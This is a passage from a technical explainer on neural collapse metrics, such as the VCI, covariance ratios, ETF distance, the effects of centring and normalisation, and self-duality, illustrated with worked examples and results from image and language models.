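The covariance ratio did not react to the stretched coordinate in the example because the class means there span the whole plane. If they do not, some invertible linear maps change it. Xu and Liu give a counterexample in two dimensions with

Σ_B = diag(1, 0) and Σ_W = diag(1, 1).

The classes differ only in the first coordinate, and both coordinates have a within-class variance of 1. The covariance ratio is 1. Adding the second coordinate to the first maps (x, y) to (x + y, y). The class means do not change, but the first coordinate now contains the variation of both, so its within-class variance is 2 and the covariance ratio rises to 2.

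The map loses no information, since an output layer can subtract the second coordinate from the first to recover x, and the VCI accordingly does not change. Before the map, Σ_T is diag(2, 1) and the VCI is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. Afterwards, Σ_T has rows (3, 1) and (1, 1), but the upper left entry of its inverse is still 1/2, so the VCI is still 0.5.

The centred class means span the between-class subspace. In general, the covariance ratio is invariant only under maps that transform this subspace and the directions perpendicular to it separately. The ratio of traces is invariant only under rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, and the VCI is invariant under every invertible linear map.

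This invariance is preferable for measuring what a newly trained linear layer could extract from the representations, but it discards relevant information about the geometry itself, such as whether contexts lie close together in the space that the model uses.

### The index as the loss of a linear probe

A linear probe is a linear layer trained on frozen representations. Suppose its target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others, and its loss is half the squared error, averaged over the inputs. Take K classes of equal size and put the global mean at the origin. The smallest possible loss follows in four steps:

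1. A probe that ignores the representation does best by predicting 1/K for every class. Its loss is (K − 1)/(2K).
2. Adding a weight vector v_c for each class c changes the loss by ½ × (the sum of v_cᵀ Σ_T v_c over all classes) − (1/K) × (the sum of v_c · μ_c over all classes). The first part is the cost of large outputs, and the second is the gain from outputs that agree with the class.
3. Setting the derivative to zero gives v_c = (1/K) Σ_T† μ_c.
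4. With these weights, the two parts add up to −Tr(Σ_T† Σ_B)/(2K).

The smallest loss is therefore

(K − 1)/(2K) − Tr(Σ_T† Σ_B)/(2K).

If Σ_B has rank K − 1, this equals (K − 1)/(2K) × VCI. The VCI is then the fraction of the squared error that remains when the probe can use the representation. In the three-class example, the loss falls from 0.333 to 0.023, or 7% of its original value.

This derivation also explains the invariance, since a probe can undo any invertible linear map by adjusting its weights. The same result holds for classes of unequal size if the target for a class with frequency π_c is 1/√π_c instead of 1 and the covariances weight each class by its frequency.

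Classes can have a VCI of 0 without having shrunk to points. In the earlier example, one class has points (5, 5) and (−5, −5), the other has (6, 5) and (−4, −5), and a linear layer can separate them without error. Their VCI is 0, but their covariance ratio is 100 and their ratio of traces is 200.

Conversely, a network with a high VCI can classify well. The ResNet-50 with a VCI of 0.720 classified 77.9% of the ImageNet test images correctly. A classification is correct if the correct class has the highest output, whereas the squared error also depends on how far each output is from 0 or 1.

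Like any regression, the probe can overfit. For randomly shuffled labels, the expected VCI is 1 − max(d, K − 1)/(N − 1), where N is the total number of inputs. With d = 2,048 dimensions, K = 1,000 classes and the 50,000 training images on which Xu and Liu computed their scores, this is 0.96, close to the 1 that meaningless labels should give. With 4,000 images it would be 0.49, which could be mistaken for substantial collapse. With d + 1 or fewer inputs in general position, the VCI is zero for any labelling.

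### Spread outside the between-class subspace

The first property of neural collapse is that Σ_W shrinks towards zero. Xu and Liu tested this for the ResNet-50 by splitting the within-class variance into a part inside the between-class subspace and a part perpendicular to it. During training on ImageNet, the part inside fell steadily, but the perpendicular part kept growing.

They prove that the loss need not prevent such growth. If the representation has more dimensions than there are classes, some direction v is orthogonal to every output weight vector. Moving one training example of each class the same distance along v, however large, leaves the logits unchanged. If all classes have equally many examples, their means shift by the same amount, so Σ_B stays the same while Σ_W grows without limit. The proof assumes that training penalises large weights but not large representations. Zhu and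 colleagues penalised both in their simplified model, which is why their optimum is fully collapsed.

The ratio of traces can therefore rise even as the classes become easier to separate. Xu and Liu found such a disagreement in a second experiment, in which they trained eleven ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. Six differed in the softmax temperature τ, which divides the logits, and the other five in the strength λ of a penalty on the similarity between images of the same class. Xu and Liu then trained linear probes on ten other image datasets. The transfer score is the average log odds of a correct answer on those datasets minus the log odds on ImageNet.

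| Network | Covariance ratio | Ratio of traces | VCI | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.1 | 15.93 | 2.83 | 0.796 | 0.325 |
| τ = 1 | 11.46 | 1.63 | 0.720 | 0.116 |
| λ = 2.5 | 13.15 | 2.78 | 0.722 | 0.044 |
| λ = 10 | 13.92 | 9.96 | 0.665 | −0.238 |

When the temperature rises, all three collapse scores fall. When the penalty gets stronger, the ratio of traces more than triples, which looks like less collapse, but the VCI falls, which looks like more collapse. The penalty pushes images of the same class apart, apparently in directions that a linear probe can ignore.

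In both groups, networks with a higher VCI transferred better, and none of the other scores had a consistent relationship with transfer. The VCI had an advantage in this comparison because the transfer scores also came from linear probes. The VCI does not determine transfer, since the networks with τ = 1 and λ = 2.5 have almost the same VCI but transfer scores of 0.116 and 0.044.

### More classes than dimensions

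If K − 1 is at least d, the class means normally span the whole space, so Σ_B has an ordinary inverse and the covariance ratio is invariant under all invertible linear maps. Xu and Liu observed the practical effect in two small vision transformers with 192 and 384 dimensions, which they trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The ratio of traces, the covariance ratio, the VCI and a score based on cosines all fell during training. In a ResNet-18 with ten classes and many more dimensions than classes, only the covariance ratio and the VCI fell consistently.

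Language models usually have more token classes than dimensions. The four models for which Abrahao analysed the larger vocabulary of the training split had 12 to 34 times as many. The between-class covariance matrix then has an inverse, but small eigenvalues remain a problem wherever the token means hardly differ along some direction.

The VCI also loses its simple interpretation. Its denominator is now d, so it still reaches zero at full collapse. But Tr(Σ_T† Σ_B) cannot exceed d, so the probe can remove at most a fraction d/(K − 1) of the squared error. For Qwen3.5 4B, which has 97 tokens per dimension, about 99% of the error would remain even if every class were a single point.

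This limit applies to squared error, not to the number of correct predictions. Suppose 100 classes have collapsed to 100 evenly spaced points on a circle in the plane. An output layer with one weight vector pointing at each point classifies every example correctly. The VCI is zero, but a probe trained with squared error still has 98% of its original loss.

### Class weights and the global mean

All formulas so far assumed classes of equal size. With unequal classes, one has to decide how much each class counts in Σ_W, in Σ_B and in the global mean. For n_c inputs in class c, N inputs in total and any fixed point g, the average squared distance of the inputs from g is

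sum of (n_c/N) σ_c² + sum of (n_c/N) ‖μ_c − g‖²,

where σ_c² is the within-class variance. The mixed terms vanish because the deviations from a class mean add up to zero. The left side is the total variance only if g is the average over all inputs. An exact split of the total variance therefore requires the same weights n_c/N in all three places. Equal weights for all classes also give an exact split, but of the variance in a rebalanced dataset in which every class is equally frequent.

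Papers on imbalanced data differ in how they weight classes and which average they centre on. Hong and Ling weight Σ_W by the number of examples and centre on the average over all examples, but they give each class the same weight in Σ_B. Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022), in *Imbalance Trouble*, centre the class means on their unweighted average when they compare them with a theoretical arrangement for unequal classes. They chose this centre because the class means in that arrangement have an unweighted average of zero, whereas the average over all examples need not be zero. Papyan and colleagues had centred on the average over all examples, which equals the unweighted average of the class means in their balanced datasets.

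Suppose class A in the example had eight contexts instead of two, with each of its points used four times. The average over all contexts would move from (0, 0) to (2, 0), but every class would still have a within-class variance of 1.

| Weights in Σ_B | Global mean | Tr(Σ_B) | Tr(Σ_W) + Tr(Σ_B) | Ratio of traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By count | (2, 0), by count | 11 | 12 | 0.091 |
| Equal | (0, 0), equal | 14 | 15 | 0.071 |
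| Equal | (2, 0), by count | 18 | 19 | 0.056 |

The total variance of the twelve contexts is 12, so only the first row splits it. The second row splits the variance of the balanced data. The third row follows Hong and Ling's convention, and its sum is not the variance of either dataset. Its between-class term is too large by 4, the squared distance between the two global means.

The error was small in Hong and Ling's experiments. Their more unequal dataset has four classes of 5,000 images, two of 3,000 and four of 1,000. If the class means formed a simplex ETF, the mixed convention would increase Tr(Σ_B) by only 4%, too little to explain the near-complete collapse they found.

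Leaving out the centring altogether can cause much larger errors. The between-class term then becomes the average of μ_c μ_cᵀ, whose trace is too large by the squared length of the global mean. If all points of the original example are moved ten units to the right, the distances between them stay the same, but the uncentred trace rises from 14 to 114 and the ratio of traces falls from 0.071 to 0.009. The network would then count as collapsed by Rupa's strictest threshold. The covariance ratio falls less, from 0.153 to 0.114, because the shift affects only one direction.

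Some networks have a non-zero global mean by design. Tirer and Bruna (2022), in *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse*, studied a simplified model with squared loss and no constant offset in the output layer. At its optimum, the class means are orthogonal and have equal length, and they form a simplex ETF only after one subtracts their average. If each of the K class means has squared length ρ, the trace of the between-class covariance is ρ without centring and ρ(1 − 1/K) with it. Omitting the centring therefore doubles the between-class term for two classes, but increases it by only 11% for ten.

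In language models the common component can be much larger. Abrahao projected the token means of four models onto the direction of the average representation. The projections had a coefficient of variation of 0.07 to 0.19, so nearly all tokens share this component. For a coefficient of variation v, the uncentred second moment along this direction is 1 + 1/v² times the variance, or roughly 30 to 200 times here.

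### Splitting the variance into three levels

With matching weights, the exact split extends to nested groups. Abrahao assigns each token c to a category k, such as a part of speech or a cluster. Let m_k be the average representation of all contexts in category k, and N_k their number. The sum of squared distances from the global mean is then the total of

- within token: the sum of n_c σ_c² over all tokens;
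- token within category: the sum of n_c ‖μ_c − m_k‖² over all tokens, where k is the category of c;
- between categories: the sum of N_k ‖m_k − μ_G‖² over all categories.

Dividing each term by the total gives the three variance shares. The first measures how much representations vary among contexts followed by the same token. The second measures how far the tokens of a category lie from their common mean, and the third measures how far apart the categories are.

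If A is a verb and B and C are nouns in the original example with six contexts, the verb mean is (4, 0) and the noun mean is (−2, 0).

| Level | Calculation | Sum of squares | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within token | 6 × 1 | 6 | 6.7% |
| Token within category | 2 × 0 + 4 × 9 | 36 | 40.0% |
| Between categories | 2 × 16 + 4 × 4 | 48 | 53.3% |
| Total | | 90 | 100% |

The within-token share equals the within-class share of 1/15, regardless of how the tokens are grouped into categories. The grouping affects only the other two shares. If A and B formed one category and C the other, the token-within-category share would rise to 50.0% and the between-category share would fall to 43.3%.

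The shares also depend on the number of categories. Splitting a category into smaller ones can only move variance from the second level to the third, and if every token has its own category, the second share is zero. The method of forming categories matters too. Clustering the token means with k-means tends to give a high between-category share because k-means minimises the variance within clusters. Between-category shares are therefore comparable only when the number of categories and the method of forming them are the same.

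Because the shares have no units, Abrahao uses them to compare models of different widths, after the CDNV variant with D⁴ gave misleading results for such comparisons. They also take little compute, since they need only a count, a mean and a variance for each token. The covariance ratio and the VCI need the full matrix Σ_W, which can't be reconstructed from the variances of the separate coordinates. But the shares have the same weakness as the ratio of traces. If one model has a few coordinates with very large within-token variance and another does not, the two models' shares can differ even when a linear layer could extract the same information from both.

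## Equal norms, equal angles and the effect of centring

Variance shares and covariance scores compare the spread within classes with the spread between them, but they measure little of how the class means are arranged. For example, ten means spread evenly around their centre can have the same between-class share as ten means in two groups. The second property of neural collapse, convergence to a simplex ETF, requires the centred class means v_c = μ_c − μ_G to have equal norms and every pair of them to have the same cosine, −1/(K−1).

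### Statistics for norms and angles

The usual norm statistic is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the K norms ‖v_c‖ divided by their mean. In the three-class example, the class means (4, 0), (−2, 3) and (−2, −3) have norms of 4, 3.61 and 3.61. The mean of these norms is 3.74 and their standard deviation is 0.19, so the coefficient is 0.050. Some software divides by K − 1 instead of K when computing the standard deviation, which gives 0.061 here but makes almost no difference for a whole vocabulary.

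Multiplying all vectors by the same number does not change this coefficient. It does change the variant used by Wu and Papyan, who take the logarithm of each norm before computing the coefficient. Multiplying every vector by 10 adds 2.30 to every log norm, which raises their mean but not their standard deviation, so in the example the variant falls from 0.037 to 0.014. Wu and Papyan report that log norms grew with model width while their variation fell, and the growth alone would produce some of that fall. Suppose the log norms have a standard deviation of 0.3 in two models, but the typical norm is 10 in the narrow model and 40 in the wide one. The variant is then 0.13 for the narrow model and 0.08 for the wide one. Reporting the standard deviation of the log norms without dividing by their mean removes this dependence on scale. In the earlier example, that standard deviation is 0.049, almost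 the same as the ordinary coefficient.

The cosine between each pair of centred means measures the angle between them. It is −0.555 for A and B and for A and C, and −0.385 for B and C. The three cosines have a mean of −0.498 and a standard deviation of 0.080. The standard deviation tests whether the angles are equal, but not whether they are as wide as possible. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, test both by averaging the absolute difference between each cosine and −1/(K−1). That average is 0.075 here.

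Computing the mean and standard deviation for a whole vocabulary does not require going through all pairs. Let u_c = v_c/‖v_c‖ be the direction of each centred mean. The sum of the matrices u_c u_cᵀ has only d × d entries, and the sum of its squared entries equals the sum of the squared cosines over all pairs, counting each pair twice and each vector once with itself. The average absolute difference has no such shortcut, so computing it requires all pairs or a random sample of them.

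The ETF distance combines norms and angles in one score. It compares the Gram matrix G, which contains the dot products of all centred class means, with the Gram matrix of a simplex ETF. In the example, G has the rows (16, −8, −8), (−8, 13, −5) and (−8, −5, 13). The simplex ETF's matrix has 1 − 1/K on the diagonal and −1/K everywhere else, up to a common factor. One divides each matrix by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and takes the Frobenius norm of the difference. The distance in the example is 0.142.

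If the class means are centred on their unweighted average, the ETF distance depends only on the eigenvalues λ_1, λ_2, … of the equally weighted Σ_B:

distance² = 2 − 2√(P/(K − 1)), with P = (λ_1 + λ_2 + …)² / (λ_1² + λ_2² + …)

P is the effective number of directions over which the class means spread. The eigenvalues in the example are 8 and 6, so P is 196/100 = 1.96, close to its maximum of 2. Since P cannot exceed d, the distance cannot get close to zero when there are many more classes than dimensions. For the 248,320 output rows and 2,560 dimensions of Qwen3.5 4B, the smallest possible distance is 1.34. It would be only 1.41 if all class means lay on one line, so the distance barely distinguishes a good arrangement from a bad one.

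Zhao, Cheng and colleagues also divide the distance by K² in their printed definition. Their datasets have ten classes, so the result could not exceed 0.014, but they report values between 0.14 and 1.15. The code presumably leaves the division out. They judge these values against the value at initialisation and the lowest value that any of their networks reached. In one comparison on images of clothing, the score ended 63% below its initial value with plain stochastic gradient descent and 32% below it with AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models. With other settings, AdamW reached 0.14, the lowest value among the best runs of four optimisers, although the output weights in that run were still poorly aligned with the class means.

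### What centring changes

All these statistics depend on where the origin is. If we move every point in the example 10 units, either along the first axis or along a new third axis, the distances between the classes stay the same, but without centring the statistics change considerably.

| Class means, without subtracting the global mean | Norm variation | Mean cosine | Standard deviation of cosines |
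|---|---|---|---|
| Original position | 0.050 | −0.498 | 0.080 |
| Moved by 10 along the first axis | 0.248 | 0.875 | 0.086 |
| Moved by 10 along a new axis | 0.006 | 0.816 | 0.018 |

After the first move, the cosine between A and B is 0.94 instead of −0.555, and the norms look much less equal. After the second move, the norms and angles both look more equal than they are, because the component that all the vectors share dominates both measurements. Centring restores the values in the first row in both cases.

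The shared component is not meaningless to a language model. The logit of token c splits into

w_c · h = w_c · μ_G + w_c · (h − μ_G),

and the first term is the same for every context. It works like a fixed bonus or penalty for each token, which a model without separate bias terms can use to favour frequent tokens. Only the second term distinguishes one context from another, so centring is appropriate for a question about how the classes differ.

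Some published formulas omit the centring. Zhang and Papyan (2026), in *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations*, define their norm and angle scores with uncentred class means, but subtract the global mean in their score for alignment with the output weights. A reader comparing such scores with another paper's has to check the code for centring.

With unequal classes, the norms and angles also depend on which global mean is subtracted. In the earlier variant of the example with eight contexts in class A, the average over all contexts is (2, 0). Subtracting it gives centred means of (2, 0), (−4, 3) and (−4, −3), with norms of 2, 5 and 5. The norm variation rises from 0.050 to 0.354 and the cosine of B and C changes from −0.385 to 0.28, although the uncentred class means are the same.

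A count-weighted centre lies closer to the frequent classes, so their centred means tend to be shorter. Abrahao centres ten category means in this way and finds that categories with more occurrences have shorter means in all 14 models, with rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.83. Part of this relationship must come from the choice of centre, and control groups with matched frequencies reproduce about 70% of it. Wu and Papyan use the unweighted average of the class means, which avoids this effect but lets many poorly estimated means influence the centre. Sampling noise also lengthens the means of rare classes, whichever centre is used.

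### Why the mean cosine proves nothing

Centring has another consequence, which makes one popular piece of evidence for a simplex ETF worthless. The centred class means add up to zero if μ_G is their unweighted average. The squared length of their sum is therefore zero as well:

0 = ‖v_1 + … + v_K‖² = (sum of ‖v_k‖² over all k) + (sum of v_j · v_k over all j ≠ k)

Dividing by K(K − 1), the number of terms with j ≠ k, shows that the average dot product of two different centred means is −1/(K−1) times the average squared norm. In the example, the dot products are −8, −8 and −5, with an average of −7, and the average squared norm is 14. If all norms are equal, dividing by the squared norm turns the dot products into cosines, so the mean cosine is exactly −1/(K−1). This holds for any equal-norm arrangement of centred means, whether or not a network learned it.

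The mean cosine between class means does not show whether the classes are distinct. Suppose four class means are at (1, 0), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (−1, 0). They are centred and have equal norms. Two pairs have a cosine of 1 and four have a cosine of −1, so the mean cosine is −2/6 = −1/3, the same as for a regular tetrahedron. But the first two classes coincide, as do the last two, and no output layer could separate them. Both the standard deviation of the cosines (0.94) and the ETF distance (0.92) detect this problem.

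When the norms differ, the mean cosine can deviate from −1/(K−1), but only upwards. If ū is the average of the K directions u_c, then

mean cosine = (K‖ū‖² − 1) / (K − 1).

The mean cosine therefore measures only the length of the average direction. Centring makes the vectors v_c sum to zero, so their directions also nearly cancel unless the long vectors tend to point one way and the short ones another.

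In the withdrawn version of his paper, Abrahao reported a mean cosine of about −0.10 for ten categories and took its closeness to −1/9 ≈ −0.111 as a sign that a simplex ETF was emerging. By the formula, a value of −0.10 only means that ū has a length of 0.1. Random groupings of the same token means scored as well or better. In the current version, he retracts the claim and warns that similar readings elsewhere may have the same flaw. He recommends examining the spread of the cosines and systematic deviations instead, and comparing both with explicit null models.

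The identity also affects how to read Wu and Papyan's results. In their larger models the mean cosine levelled off at about 0.001, which corresponds to an average direction with a length of 0.03. They measure how unequal the angles are by dividing the standard deviation of the cosines by their mean. This ratio rose as the models grew, and they suggest that interference became concentrated in certain pairs of tokens. But the mean was also falling. If the standard deviation stayed at 0.04, a fall in the mean from 0.01 to 0.001 would raise the ratio from 4 to 40 without any concentration. Since centring pushes the mean towards zero, the standard deviation should be reported without dividing it by the mean.

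For a count-weighted centre, a weighted version of the identity holds. Let π_k be the share of contexts in class k. The sum of π_k v_k is zero, and expanding its squared length gives

sum of π_j π_k (v_j · v_k) over all j ≠ k = −(sum of π_k² ‖v_k‖² over all k).

In the example with eight contexts in A, the shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and both sides equal −3.17. The ordinary mean cosine no longer has to equal −1/(K−1), and here it is −0.44 instead of −0.50. This difference comes from the unequal counts and, again, is not evidence about learning.

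### When normalisation fixes the length

Centring is not the only source of built-in relationships. Many language models pass the last representation through a normalisation layer before the unembedding. RMSNorm, a common type, divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, so that every vector has length R = √d. The average squared length of the vectors in a class is always the squared norm of the class mean plus the within-class variance σ_c². If all vectors have length R, then

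‖μ_c‖² + σ_c² = R²

for every class. For example, (5, 0) and (3, 4) both have length 5. Their mean (4, 2) has a squared norm of 20, and each point lies at a squared distance of 5 from it.

Under this constraint, the norm of an uncentred class mean determines the within-class variance, so a network cannot shrink a class without lengthening its mean. Norms can then be unequal simply because some tokens are more ambiguous than others. In the earlier calculation with two fully collapsed types of context, a class with a share p of type X has a variance of p(1 − p)D². If the two points are at right angles, D² is 2R², and the mean has length R for a token that follows only one type and 0.71R for a token that follows both equally often. A token with a single sampled context always has a mean of the maximum length R, whatever its true variance.

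Centred norms are less tightly constrained, because

‖μ_c − μ_G‖² = R² − σ_c² − 2 μ_c · μ_G + ‖μ_G‖².

If all class means have about the same dot product with the global mean, the centred norm still falls almost one for one as the within-class variance rises. Testing separately for equal norms then adds little to comparing the within-class variances.

Averaging over all contexts shows that the squared norm of the global mean, the between-class variance and the within-class variance add up to R², provided all three weight the classes by count. Zhang and Papyan's language models meet the equal-norm condition exactly, apart from rounding. They use RMSNorm without trainable parameters and measure representations right after it, so R² equals the model's width, which is 768, 1,280 or 1,920. Zhang and Papyan replace some attention heads with "Laplacian" heads, which output the difference between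 a position's vector and an attention-weighted average. Models with more of these heads had a smaller fraction of their variance within next-token classes. Because all vectors have the same length, a few unusually long representations cannot have produced this result.

Most normalisation layers also multiply each coordinate by a learned gain, which breaks the constraint unless all gains have the same absolute value. Suppose the gains are 2 and 1. A class with the points (5, 0) and (3, 4) is mapped to (10, 0) and (6, 4), whose average squared length is 76. A class with the points (0, 5) and (4, 3) is mapped to (0, 5) and (8, 3), whose average squared length is 49. Within each class, the squared norm of the mean and the variance still add up to the average squared length, but this total now differs between classes.

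Measuring the vectors before the gains are applied restores the constraint. Multiplying the coordinates of the unembedding rows by the gains instead leaves every logit unchanged. LayerNorm, an older type of normalisation, also adds a learned offset, which moves all vectors equally and can be undone by subtracting it. The constraint does not apply to the second-to-last layer, which Abrahao uses, because vectors there have not yet passed through the final normalisation.

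### When the simplex ETF is the wrong target

The optimality result of Zhu and colleagues assumes equally frequent classes and enough dimensions. Under other conditions, theory predicts other arrangements, so a network at its optimum would have norm or angle statistics above zero. The table lists the values for class means under four sets of conditions, assuming complete collapse within classes.

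| Conditions | Predicted arrangement | Norm variation | Standard deviation of cosines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 equally frequent classes, at least 9 dimensions | Simplex ETF | 0 | 0 |
| 6 equally frequent classes, 4 dimensions | Groups at right angles to each other | 0 | 0.24 or 0.27 |
| 248,320 equally frequent classes, 2,560 dimensions | Nearly uniform on a sphere | 0 | About 0.020 |
| 10 classes, five of them ten times as frequent as the rest, at least 9 dimensions | SELI geometry | 0.26 | 0.044 |

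**Slightly more classes than dimensions.** With d + 2 to 2d classes in d dimensions, many different arrangements meet the condition of Alcala and colleagues that no cosine is positive. For example, six classes in four dimensions can form a tetrahedron in three dimensions and two opposite vectors in the fourth, or two triangles in perpendicular planes. A model that reads text byte by byte has 256 classes and would fall into this range with 128 to 254 dimensions.

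The tetrahedron with the opposite pair gives the lower loss below a certain softmax temperature, and the two triangles give the lower loss above a higher threshold. Both have a mean cosine of −0.2, which follows from the centring identity. The two triangles are closer to a simplex ETF when measured by the standard deviation of the cosines (0.24 against 0.27), but the tetrahedron with the pair is closer when measured by the average absolute difference from −1/(K−1) (0.21 against 0.24). In this range it makes more sense to report the largest pairwise cosine, which is zero for every optimal arrangement.

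**Many more classes than dimensions.** When the classes far outnumber the dimensions, the natural target is hyperspherical uniformity, meaning that the directions of the class means cover the sphere evenly. Wu and Papyan measure it with the logarithm of the inverse distance between two directions:

log(1/‖u_i − u_j‖) = −½ log(2 − 2 cos(u_i, u_j))

The score is −0.69 for opposite vectors, −0.35 for vectors at right angles and 1.96 for a pair with a cosine of 0.99. It becomes infinite when two directions coincide, so it is very sensitive to pairs that point in nearly the same direction. Its mean is −0.5479 in the three-class example and −0.5493 for an equilateral triangle. For the four class means that coincide in pairs, the score is infinite, even though the mean cosine has its ideal value.

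For small cosines, the score is about −0.347 + cos/2 + cos²/4. Centring largely determines the average of the middle term, so the useful information is in the squared cosines and in the few pairs that lie very close together. The average squared cosine has a lower limit of its own, known as the Welch bound. The d × d sum of the matrices u_c u_cᵀ has trace K, so its squared entries add up to at least K²/d. Removing the K terms in which a vector meets itself, and dividing by the number of remaining terms, gives

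average squared cosine ≥ (K − d) / (d(K − 1)).

For Qwen3.5 4B, the square root of this bound is 0.0197. Random directions in 2,560 dimensions have an average squared cosine of 1/d, whose square root is 0.0198, so a good value requires no learned arrangement. A large deviation is more informative because it shows that the class means crowd into part of the space. The log-distance score should likewise be compared with the score of K random directions in the same number of dimensions, since random and optimal arrangements score almost the same.

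Uniformity is also not obviously desirable for a vocabulary. The theory behind it treats all classes as equally frequent and equally different. "Grey" and "gray" are spellings of the same word, so it is reasonable for a model to place their means close together, but this worsens the log-distance score.

**Unequal class sizes.** Imbalance changes the target even when there are enough dimensions. Thrampoulidis and colleagues study the case in which some classes have r times as many examples as the others. In their simplified model without a penalty on large weights, every class still collapses to a point. The optimal logits are also simple: up to a common factor, the correct class always gets 1 − 1/K and every other class gets −1/K. But the vectors that produce these logits no longer form a simplex ETF. The paper calls the result the simplex-encoded-labels interpolation (SELI) geometry. If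 half of the classes are frequent, the squared norms of the class means have the ratio

‖μ_frequent‖² / ‖μ_rare‖² = [(1 − 2/K)/√r + s] / [(1 − 2/K) + s], where s = 1/(K√((r + 1)/2)).

For ten classes and r = 10 the ratio is 0.35, so the means of frequent classes are 0.59 times as long as those of rare classes. The output weights of frequent classes, in contrast, are 1.63 times as long as those of rare classes. The cosine between the means of two rare classes is −0.19 and that between the means of two frequent classes is −0.07, instead of −0.11 for every pair. The ETF distance of this arrangement is 0.48, more than three times that of the three-class example, although the network has fully reached its optimum.

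Thrampoulidis and colleagues therefore replace the Gram matrix of the ETF with that of the SELI geometry and compute the distance in the same way. They trained image classifiers on unbalanced versions of three datasets, and the class means and output weights approached the SELI geometry much faster than they approached the ETF. The fit worsened as the imbalance increased and was generally worse for the representations than for the output weights.

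A possible reason is the penalty on large weights. With balanced classes, the optimum is a simplex ETF for any penalty strength that does not shrink everything to zero. With three or more unbalanced classes, the optimum matches the SELI geometry exactly only in the limit as the penalty goes to zero. The theory also requires at least K − 1 dimensions for K classes, so it can provide a target for broad categories such as parts of speech, but not for the individual tokens of a large vocabulary.

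### Weight decay and the number of token types

Categories of tokens have an additional source of imbalance. A category can be large because its tokens occur often or because it contains many different tokens, known as token types. Abrahao shows that a penalty on the unembedding rows depends on the number of types. Let w̄_k be the average row of the tokens in category k, and m_k the number of its types. The squared norms of all rows then add up to

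(sum of m_k ‖w̄_k‖² over all categories) + (sum of squared distances of the rows from their category's average).

For a category with 900 types, the penalty sum therefore includes ‖w̄_k‖² 900 times. How often the tokens occur affects only the prediction loss.

With two categories, if the choice of a token within its category does not depend on the context, the loss depends on the average rows only through their difference. Suppose this difference must have length 10, and the categories have 900 and 100 types. Rows of length 5 on opposite sides of the origin would give a sum of squared norms, over all types, of 900 × 25 + 100 × 25 = 25,000. The smallest possible sum is 900 × 1 + 100 × 81 = 9,000, with rows of length 1 for the large category and length 9 for the small one. In general, the norms that minimise the sum are inversely proportional to the numbers of types, however often the categories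 occur.

For more than two categories, Abrahao derives the optimal arrangement in the limit where the penalty goes to zero. The order of the norms still mostly follows the number of types, but frequency can change the order when two categories are close. In 2,000 random cases, the norms were in exactly the predicted order 91% of the time for three categories and 69% for four. An earlier draft predicted that frequent categories would have longer output rows, as in the SELI geometry, where the penalty is the same for every class.

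The result predicts the norms of output rows better than those of category means. The means of categories with many types should also be shorter, but this effect is weaker and disappears as the penalty goes to zero. In four language models, Abrahao found that categories with more types had shorter average rows in all 24 combinations of model, text sample and number of clusters, with a median rank correlation of −0.54. The norm fell much more slowly than in inverse proportion to the number of types. On a log-log plot, the slopes were between −0.03 and −0.36, compared with −1 in the exact solution for two categories.

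This agreement is only moderate evidence that weight decay is the cause. Averaging shortens a vector even without any training. The mean of m independent random rows has length proportional to 1/√m, a slope of −0.5. Shuffling the rows among categories of the same sizes would show how much of the correlation comes from averaging. The derivation also assumes that the choice within a category does not depend on the context, which Abrahao himself describes as false for trained models.

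In the theory, the penalty is part of the loss, but the models Abrahao examined were trained with AdamW, which shrinks the weights in a separate step. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues point out that the two procedures are equivalent for plain gradient descent but not for adaptive optimisers. When they gradually moved the weight decay from the separate step into the gradient, keeping its total strength constant, the ETF distance fell smoothly and validation accuracy hardly changed. Abrahao has not yet tested his explanation directly by training models without weight decay.

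## Comparing class means with the output weights

A language model makes predictions by multiplying each representation by the unembedding rows. Researchers compute the class means afterwards, and the model doesn't use them for prediction. Under self-duality, the third property of neural collapse, each row w_c still points in the same direction as the centred class mean v_c = μ_c − μ_G. Without self-duality, the class means can be arranged differently from the unembedding rows.

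### Distances, cosines and products

Suppose the output rows of the three-class example are (1, 0) for A, (−0.5, 1) for B and (−0.5, −1) for C. The class means are (4, 0), (−2, 3) and (−2, −3). Let W and M be the matrices that contain the output rows and the centred class means, with one class per row. Papyan and colleagues divide each matrix by its Frobenius norm and plot the squared distance between them:

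‖W/‖W‖_F − M/‖M‖_F‖_F² = 2 − 2 (w_1 · v_1 + … + w_K · v_K) / (‖W‖_F ‖M‖_F)

In the example, each of the three dot products is 4, and the squared norms of the matrices are 3.5 and 42, so the squared distance is 2 − 24/√147 = 0.021. This squared distance is 0 for proportional matrices, about 2 for unrelated ones and 4 for opposite ones. The formal definition in the same paper uses the unsquared distance, which is 0.143 here.

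This score also depends on norms. In the SELI geometry, frequent classes have shorter class means but longer output rows than rare classes. For ten classes with a tenfold imbalance, these differences in norm would give a squared distance of 0.23 even if every row pointed exactly along its class mean.

The per-class cosine, which Wu and Papyan use, ignores the norms:

cos_c = (w_c · v_c) / (‖w_c‖ ‖v_c‖)

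It is 1 for A and 0.992 for B and C. Each class has its own value, so one can also see which tokens are poorly aligned.

Zhu and colleagues use the product W Mᵀ, whose entry in row j and column k is the dot product of output row j with centred class mean k. They divide it by its Frobenius norm and measure its distance from the matrix of a simplex ETF, scaled in the same way. In the example, every diagonal entry of the product is 4 and every other entry is −2. The product is proportional to the ETF matrix, so the score is 0. However, neither the rows nor the class means form a simplex ETF, and B's row is not quite parallel to its class mean. The score therefore measures only whether the class means receive ideal logits. Kothapalli scales each centred class mean to length 1 before multiplying, which gives a score of 0.048.

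### When the best output layer is self-dual

Papyan and colleagues prove that the first two properties imply self-duality, and their proof shows why self-duality can fail when those properties don't hold. With squared error and classes of equal size, the best output row for class c is (1/K) Σ_T† v_c, the formula derived earlier for the linear probe.

1. If every class has shrunk to its mean, the total covariance Σ_T equals the between-class covariance, which is (1/K) MᵀM.
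2. The best output matrix is then W = M (MᵀM)†.
3. If the class means form a simplex ETF, all non-zero eigenvalues of MᵀM have the same value λ. The formula reduces to W = M/λ, so each row is parallel to its class mean.

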